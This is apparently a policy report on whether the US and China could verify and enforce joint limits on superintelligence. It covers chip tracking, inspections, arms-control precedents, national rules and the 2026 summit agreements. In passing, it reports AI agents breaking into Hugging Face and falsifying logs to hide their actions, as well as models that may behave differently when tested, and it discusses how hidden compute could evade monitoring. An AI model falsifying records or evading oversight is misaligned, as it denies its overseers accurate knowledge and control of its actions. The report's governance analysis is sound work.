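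The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or make training easier to hide. Without such a ban, developers could keep improving AI while staying under the limits on computing power.

#### Countries that refuse

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft therefore gives other countries a reason to join. Members may own and make AI chips under supervision, while non-members can buy neither the chips nor the machines that make them. A country that still tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and visa bans, then cyberattacks, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips or let inspectors disable them.

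### What inspectors could check now

The supply of new chips is the easiest part to monitor, because few companies can make them. The bottlenecks are TSMC, the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the three firms that make the high-speed memory AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that tracking every new chip is feasible today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites.

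Some of the tools for verifying a joint standard could be ready soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to establish where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for export controls but think these could also help monitor an international agreement. China might be reluctant to accept tools first designed to keep chips away from it.

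Large data centres are also easy to detect. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. The next table combines their findings on detection with the training speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, extended to larger groups of chips.

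| H100-equivalents | What an outsider would see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Distinctive cooling equipment, usually visible by satellite | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

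Whether satellites are enough therefore depends largely on the limit chosen. Two of the other proposals set the ban at 10^27 FLOP. To reach that level, a violator would need either a data centre big enough for satellites to spot or a very long time. MIRI's limit is a thousand times lower, and a hidden group of 1,000 chips could exceed it in less than two weeks. The lower limit gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to enforce.

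#### What the chips are doing

Satellite images can't show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one, but inspectors could make large training runs very inefficient by dividing the chips into small groups connected by slow cables. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while running a finished model requires much less. Inspectors could also ask the owner for a record of the work and repeat part of it on other machines to see whether the results match.

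In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) called this research early-stage and said that current chips are not secure enough to report on themselves, because the government being checked would own them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that controls built into chips are feasible in principle but unevenly developed. MIRI's draft puts secure versions two to five years away, and until then inspectors would need to be on site.

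*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data passing between an AI cluster and the outside world without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still have to work out from the record whether the cluster's owner had broken a rule.

#### Declared tests

Governments can check a safety test by repeating it on the same model. This is easiest for open-weight models, as when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro without China's help. For a closed model, the developer has to give examiners access, and the examiners have to be sure it is the model the company really uses. A good result may also be misleading if the model behaves differently during testing.

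### What would be hard to check

#### Hidden chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. They conclude that if a government were hiding its chips, nobody could rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. These estimates come from public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

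#### Better algorithms

On past trends, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that pace, 16 chips could do in about a month what used to take them two years. A treaty that limited only computing power would have to keep lowering its threshold, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

Banning the research itself is difficult because much of it needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with fewer than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice that many chips without declaring them. The paper lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside companies and sting operations, though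 some are not ready to use.

A ban could still slow research considerably. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and larger experiments are easier to detect. Most researchers would also want to avoid prison. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Automating AI research makes a joint standard harder to verify and enforce, because AI systems that do research are easier to copy and hide than human experts. MIRI's draft let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI has since begun to speed up its own development, so inspectors would also need to know what the permitted models were working on. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

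#### Models already released

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. MIRI's draft treaty is therefore meant only to stop people from greatly improving such models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already received more training than the draft would allow. Each open-weight model released before a treaty takes effect adds to the number that the treaty cannot control.

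#### Chips made in China

MIRI's draft relies on a narrow chip supply chain, but acknowledges that China is developing its own. Monitoring TSMC would not reveal what Chinese factories make, so China would have to let inspectors into them. Those factories would still be large and hard to conceal. Enforcement is the greater difficulty, because the more chips China makes for itself, the less it loses if other countries stop supplying it.

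China could also sell chips to countries that refused the treaty, and research on nuclear weapons suggests that this would matter a great deal. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on whether the main suppliers of nuclear technology restrict sales together. If they don't, more sellers enter the market and compete for buyers. Today, the United States and its allies restrict sales of AI chips, and they aim these controls mostly at China. Enforcing a joint standard on third countries would require China to help restrict sales.

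### Refusing to host models that fail

A much lighter design would regulate access to customers, not training. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that a neutral body set tests for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Approved auditors would test models before release and certify those that passed. In the United States, cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would have to refuse any foreign open-weight model without a certificate. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one.

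This could work with current technology and without inspectors in the other country, since a company that hosts an open-weight model already has the whole file and can have it tested. It would also put pressure on developers, because a Chinese, French or Korean company whose model failed the tests would lose the customers who use it through these hosts. According to an analyst MacCarthy cites, Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers.

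But the pressure works only on developers that want customers in the United States or China. A government building AI for its own army doesn't need those customers, and a company would not need a certificate for an unreleased model such as OpenAI's runaway agent. People could also download a rejected model from a server in another country. Each government might be tempted to write tests that its rival's companies would fail, and MacCarthy warns that some American officials already want to protect their own industry. Refusing to host models could spread a standard for products but not enforce a ban on building superintelligence.

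#### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used access to markets to enforce an environmental rule. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They also stopped trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

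The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but a company that gives up superintelligence has nothing equivalent to sell. Much more money is also at stake in AI. In an August 2025 talk, Scher put the CFC market at about $10 billion and Nvidia's stock market value at $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company. Scher's own rough guess was that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. The protocol is good evidence that trade restrictions can bring reluctant countries into a treaty, but only once the largest economies have decided they can do without the product.

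### The nuclear precedent

The best example of two hostile superpowers imposing a rule on everyone else is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Before they restricted nuclear technology, the United States and the Soviet Union shared it with their allies in the 1950s, and soon afterwards they worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to keep that help peaceful, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019).

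Under the NPT, five countries could keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised not to help anyone else get such weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. BASIC, a British think tank, stresses that the treaty's negotiators meant these promises to depend on one another, and that the bargain is under increasing strain.

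The superpowers also pressured individual countries. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models this pressure as a mix of threats and bribes tailored to each state. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States warned South Korea that a nuclear weapons programme would put their alliance at risk, and South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

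Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain why both bribes and threats were necessary. They argue that the superpowers had to work together to coerce some states, but could do so only because most others complied voluntarily. In their account, the superpowers cooperated because the spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted their alliances. They support the theory with records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

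The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes part of this explanation in a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017). He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb, and to the fact that the superpowers had become roughly equal and could destroy each other. If Nuti is right, the precedent is less encouraging for AI, because the United States still leads China and no third country's AI programme frightens Beijing as a nuclear-armed West Germany would have frightened Moscow.

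#### Who stayed out

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Sanctions supported by both the United States and China did not make it disarm. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although more than 30 have explored getting them.

Enforcement can easily give way to other priorities, as it did with Pakistan. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. In another review that Maddux introduces, Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, then US defence secretary, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The United States and China would be similarly tempted to overlook violations of the AI rules by useful allies. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects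 and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that growing great-power rivalry is already eroding the cooperation that held the nuclear system together.

#### How far the case carries over

Like the proposed AI agreements, the NPT involved two rivals that controlled most of a technology and other countries that depended on them for it. But the NPT let five countries keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else, whereas MIRI's draft would hold the United States and China to the same limits as other members. Smaller countries might find that fairer, although they would still have no vote on the Council.

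Other differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a general problem with technology that has both military and civilian uses. States want to limit the weapons without losing the civilian benefits. Countries can run nuclear power stations without building bombs, so the NPT could offer nuclear power and forbid the bombs. With AI, the model that is most useful to a drug company may also be the most dangerous.

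An AI agreement might also have to be nearly perfect. The NPT has survived even though four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons. But Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and if so, an AI agreement that worked only as well as the NPT would not be enough. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or would emerge gradually could reasonably accept a treaty that stops most countries most of the time.

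### Why rivals rarely accept inspections

The NPT mainly restricted countries other than the superpowers, which found it much harder to limit their own weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this difficulty to inspections, which have to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they help its enemy attack it. Often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

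"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement can also reveal enough to threaten the inspected country's security. It examines three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had nothing left to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without entering shipyards. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

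Data centres seem to fall on the wrong side of this line. Satellites can find the large ones, but checking what the chips are doing requires access, and an inspector with access might steal a model or learn about military work. Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips into known facilities would make them easier to disable if a country broke the rules. It would also give a rival a list of targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. MIRI's draft tries to reduce these risks by allowing more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but these automated methods are among the least developed.

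### Can a pact work without trust?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement can work without trust, shared values or perfect verification, as long as cheating is likely enough to be caught, and the consequences serious enough, that both countries are better off complying. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which work must slow down or stop when those signs appear.

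Coe and Vaynman's model supports the logic. In simplified form, a country will keep an agreement if:

chance of being caught × what it would lose if caught ≥ what it expects to gain by cheating

Suppose a country expects to gain 20 by cheating and would lose 50 if caught. It will comply as long as the chance of being caught is at least 40%, even if neither side believes in the other's good intentions.

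By the same formula, if the country would lose only 10, it will cheat even if it is certain to be caught, so detection alone is not enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington has typically been reluctant to act when an opponent breaks an agreement, because it wants to protect the agreement. Technical research has done little to address this reluctance. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation.

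Penalties are easiest to imagine against a third country. If the United States and China both cut off a smaller state's chips, cloud services and trade, few governments could ignore it. Money laundering rules are already enforced in a similar way. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business with them. A determined government can endure severe isolation to get a weapon, as North Korea has shown, but North Korea would find advanced AI chips much harder to make than plutonium.

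Punishing the United States or China would be far harder. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council needs both countries' consent to decide that a member has broken the rules, so either could block a finding against itself. Any member may still act alone on credible evidence, and the others are asked not to treat this as aggression. But a nuclear power seems very unlikely to accept a strike on its data centres on those terms.

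If the United States or China cheated, the most credible penalty would be for the other to stop complying and start racing again. This threat would deter cheating only if the honest country could catch up in time. A country with 100,000 hidden chips could exceed MIRI's training limit in three hours, though building superintelligence would presumably take much longer. Wagman's early warning signs would let the response start sooner. Having fewer chips in existence would also help, but Scher and colleagues decided against destroying chips because people would lose the benefits of the AI that the treaty still allows.

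## How far have the United States and China gone by December 2026?

By early December 2026, the United States and China each had rules for their own AI companies. Together they had set up an official dialogue, agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to American officials, promised to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither government had accepted a limit on AI that would need inspectors. Tegmark predicts that national rules will come first and lead to joint action.

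### American rules

Donald Trump undid much of federal AI safety policy when he returned to office. Connecticut Public (2026) reported in May that he revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI within days, and that his officials later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also fought state AI laws, which he called a "patchwork". His tone changed in the spring after Anthropic warned about its Mythos model, and he told Fox News that "there should be regulations on AI".

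An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but officials acted that month as if one existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

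If that is right, the United States can now stop a model's release, which is the main power that Tegmark's national standards require. But it has no published standard. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials check for signs that a model might escape control or mainly assess how useful it would be to hackers. A review shortly before release would also have missed OpenAI's runaway agents, because they were still experimental.

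State laws come closer to addressing Tegmark's concern. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control, and to report serious safety incidents to a state agency. But a developer can comply without proving that it can control its model. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois's outside audits will start later.

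Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
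- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to Tegmark's comparison with the FDA.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The last of these could really limit development, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it this month, those measures would start in mid-2028, after the end-of-2027 deadline that a strict scorer would set for Tegmark's national standards. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Some members want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence,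 and wrote that this "can't wait until 2027", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

### Chinese rules

China has regulated AI for longer and in more detail than the United States. Sheehan calls its regulations the most extensive in the world. Developers must register their models and have them tested, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards for registration and testing.

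Under China's 2024 standard TC260-003, for example, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. Unacceptable content ranges from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. Under the standard, developers should also pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but there is no test for either.

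More recent rules have extended the system beyond what chatbots may say. Sheehan lists mandatory labels for AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and "emerging safeguards" for AI agents, which act on their own. The rules on agents relate most closely to loss of control. Chinese cybersecurity authorities also published a safety framework in September 2025 that discusses loss of control directly, but companies do not have to follow it.

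Sheehan thinks China did all this without dramatically slowing innovation. That is some evidence against Speaker Johnson's warning that safeguards would make the United States lose the race. But filtering a chatbot's answers slows developers fairly little, while a rule that held back a model until its developer could show it was controllable might slow them a great deal, and no country has tried one.

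| Rule | Does it bind companies? | Does it deal with loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| American pre-release framework (June 2026) | Voluntary on paper | Unclear, because the government has not published it |
| American export controls on models | Yes | No, they govern foreign access |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Yes, through plans and incident reports |
| Chinese registration and testing | Yes | Very little |
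| Chinese labelling and companion chatbot rules | Yes | No |
| Chinese safeguards for agents | Still emerging | Partly |
| Chinese safety framework (September 2025) | No | Yes |

The binding national rules mostly address issues other than loss of control, and the Chinese document that addresses loss of control most directly is not binding. None of these rules requires a company to show a regulator that it can control a model before releasing it. The two systems are still parallel standards in a loose sense, because officials in both countries can now delay a public release.

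### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The Geneva talks of 14 May 2024 produced no joint text, and each government published its own account. The Americans wrote that they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese wrote that they had objected to American restrictions.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed to keeping people, not AI, in control of nuclear weapons. This remains the firmest commitment on AI between the two countries, because both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting in nearly the same words. Neither account mentions any way to check it.

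The next result came 18 months later, after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, several days after the summit ended, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue about it (South China Morning Post, 2026).

Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of that summit and found that the White House had presented a package of practical deals while Beijing had presented a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Liu concludes that they meant different things by it and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity would be much less useful in an AI agreement, because officials would eventually have to decide whether a particular training run had broken the rules.

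### Two texts of the Washington agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, produced the most detailed written record so far. The White House published a fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published a list of outcomes in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments did not sign a joint document.

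| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
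| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

Apart from the name of the technology, the two texts are worded so similarly that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. The earlier exchange may have been the previous weekend's meetings, where Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials, according to Berkowitz.

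The two governments have a minor disagreement over terminology. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept using its own. It neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed. The American fact sheet therefore lists as agreed something that the Chinese side treated as an American preference. This is a reason to be cautious about other agreements that only one government has announced.

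Neither text restricts what anyone may build, and Trump had said beforehand that he did not want restrictions. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic at the summit but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also". Xi did not publicly propose a limit either.

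### What the incident channel still needs

Neither text specifies which incidents count, how quickly one government must tell the other, or who will answer. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked several specialists what the channel would need to work.

The analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. The channel therefore depends on national rules, because a government cannot pass on a warning it never received. The reports required by California's law go to the state, which does not run the channel with Beijing.

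The July break-in at Hugging Face also showed that a company may not have accurate information to report. According to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part, and they falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so at least one incident of this kind has already crossed a border.

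The specialists would set different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If agents like OpenAI's had broken into a Chinese company and done little damage, Triolo's trigger would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not have. A lower threshold gives more warning but makes each government admit to more embarrassing failures and reveal more about its companies' unreleased systems.

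Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has no reason to report an attack it ordered, so the channel offers little protection against hostile acts.

According to Xinhua's list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI system disrupted a military network and commanders had only minutes to decide what had happened.

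Chris McGuire, who favours strict chip controls, said the September results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent spoke about the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York. In prepared remarks, he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and for keeping human judgement in command.

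The exchange of testing methods goes beyond the September texts, which cover only an exchange of "views". It is also the proposal most likely to lead to a joint standard, because two governments that have compared their tests might then adopt the same one. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and the Chinese government did not publish a matching statement.

The most important AI result of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November was a promise to keep people involved in military decisions. It became public only a day later, in Bessent's interview with CNBC, and VOA found that neither government had included it in any written statement about the talks. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports that, in Xinhua's account, Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's proposal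 does not mention the armed forces.

The Shenzhen promise is therefore much broader than the nuclear commitment made in Lima, but the evidence for it is weaker. Even Bessent described it in two ways in the same sentence, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first version would clearly cover a single drone choosing a target.

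Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the narrower version. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its enemies. Liao supports the promise but thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

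#### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the exchange both governments had scheduled for November took place. Reports of the summit by VOA, Frudd and The Straits Times describe what the presidents discussed but do not mention a separate session at which experts compared tests. Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. There is also no public sign that the incident channel has started operating.

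No new agreement on AI has emerged as of early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Florida, and the trade truce they extended in September runs out in early January. If the two governments have held a session of the dialogue without announcing it, the G20 would be a natural place to publish a result.

### Conflicting signals from Washington

Trump has given support to both sides of the argument about whether he wants joint rules, sometimes within the same week.

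| Subject | Signals in favour of joint rules | Signals against |
|---|---|---|
| Working with Xi | After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News, "we're going to work together on reasonable regulations" | Around the time of the September summit, he said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies |
| International rules | On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with China | In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" |
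| Speed of development | Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would guard against shared risks | In September Trump asked American companies not to slow down |
| Chips | China may still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence | On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened controls on chips and on renting them abroad |

The Fox News remark is the most encouraging of these. Trump told the correspondent Aishah Hasnie that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that in September he had taken nearly the opposite position, objecting to the cost to American companies. He raised the same concern with Hasnie, saying he would not accept regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", so he may not have changed his mind in the two months between.

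The remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to international bodies and expensive rules. He could then favour an inexpensive arrangement between two presidents while rejecting a global regulator. The incident channel and the promise about military decisions fit this description, since neither costs American AI companies anything. A moratorium on AGI does not, because it would ban the product that much of those companies' value depends on.

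When asked how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the AI race, Bessent said the two were "very different". Yet he expects to share testing methods with China and also treats Chinese models as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead.

The chip controls are better evidence of American priorities than any of the remarks, because companies have to obey the controls. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before Trump met Xi, which suggests Washington did not think the talks required a concession. Bessent also said China had ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, although he thought that industry was probably many years behind. If China no longer wants the chips the United States is willing to sell, Washington has less to offer in any later bargain over safety.

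### Where this stands on the scale of cooperation

None of the results goes beyond the third of the six degrees, which run from official talks to joint enforcement on third countries.

| Result | Degree | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in Geneva (2024) and the dialogue agreed in Beijing and Washington (2026) | 1, official talks | A common position that both governments publish |
| Exchange of testing methods, which Bessent expects | 1, official talks | Agreement to use the same test (degree 4) |
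| Lima commitment on nuclear decisions | 2, shared declaration | A way to check it (degree 5) |
| Incident channel | 2, shared declaration, until it operates | A common threshold for reporting (close to degree 4) |
| Shenzhen promise on military decisions | 2 at most, since only one side has described it | A joint text that defines "major", with monitoring (degree 5) |
| National rules | 3, parallel standards, in part | The same evidence about control required in both countries |

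The incident channel is the hardest to classify because it would not set a rule for AI models. But to share a reporting threshold, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a serious AI failure, which they would also need to do before writing a common safety test.

#### Which of Tegmark's steps have begun?

Tegmark's first step, in which each government realises that nobody could control an AGI, has only partly begun. Xi has spoken about loss of control, and the Party's theory journal has published on it. Trump has said AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". But at the press conference where he announced the joint guardrails, he also said "whoever wins SI wins", which contradicts Tegmark's argument.

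The second step, national standards, has begun, at least in form. As Tegmark predicted, both governments can delay a model's release, and neither acquired that power to carry out an agreement with the other. But the United States seems to have acted mainly because of what hackers could do with models like Mythos, and China built its system mainly to control information. Governments with those aims could keep strengthening their rules for years without asking whether a developer can control its model. Their existing powers would still be useful if leaders came to fear that developers couldn't, because a regulator that can already stop a release would need only a new reason to do so.

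In the third step, the two governments start to worry about everyone else. So far they worry mostly about each other. They are also competing for other countries' support. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). In the September texts, both governments wrote that Iran must not develop nuclear weapons, which is an example of what joint pressure might look like. Neither text includes a comparable demand about AI in a third country.

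The last step, a worldwide moratorium, has not begun, and neither president has asked for one.

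## How have earlier predictions of international AI coordination turned out?

Researchers and diplomats have called for international rules on AI since at least 2015, and two of their best-known deadlines fall at the end of 2026. The four efforts that have drawn the most attention are a treaty on autonomous weapons, an international agency for AI, the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, and a set of "red lines" that no AI system should cross.

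Each statement below gets one of five verdicts: right, wrong, partly right, not yet due, or never a prediction. A statement that only called for a treaty counts as "never a prediction", even if no treaty followed, but the results also record whether governments met the goal.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Their *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, now has more than 34,000 signatures. The researchers were not predicting a ban, since they gave no date and did not say that governments would agree to one.

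The 2015 open letter *Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers* predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race was "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. It also predicted that the technology would be feasible within years, not decades. The forecast is partly right so far. The technology did prove feasible in that time, but according to activists cited in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in only a few conflict zones.

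In a July 2023 policy paper quoted by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that he repeated the appeal that October with the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross. He made it again in 2025.

Most governments seemed sympathetic. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the second resolution set up only informal consultations because a few states, notably the United States, opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

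The main talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They still managed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995, before armies relied on them. In September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its report by consensus.

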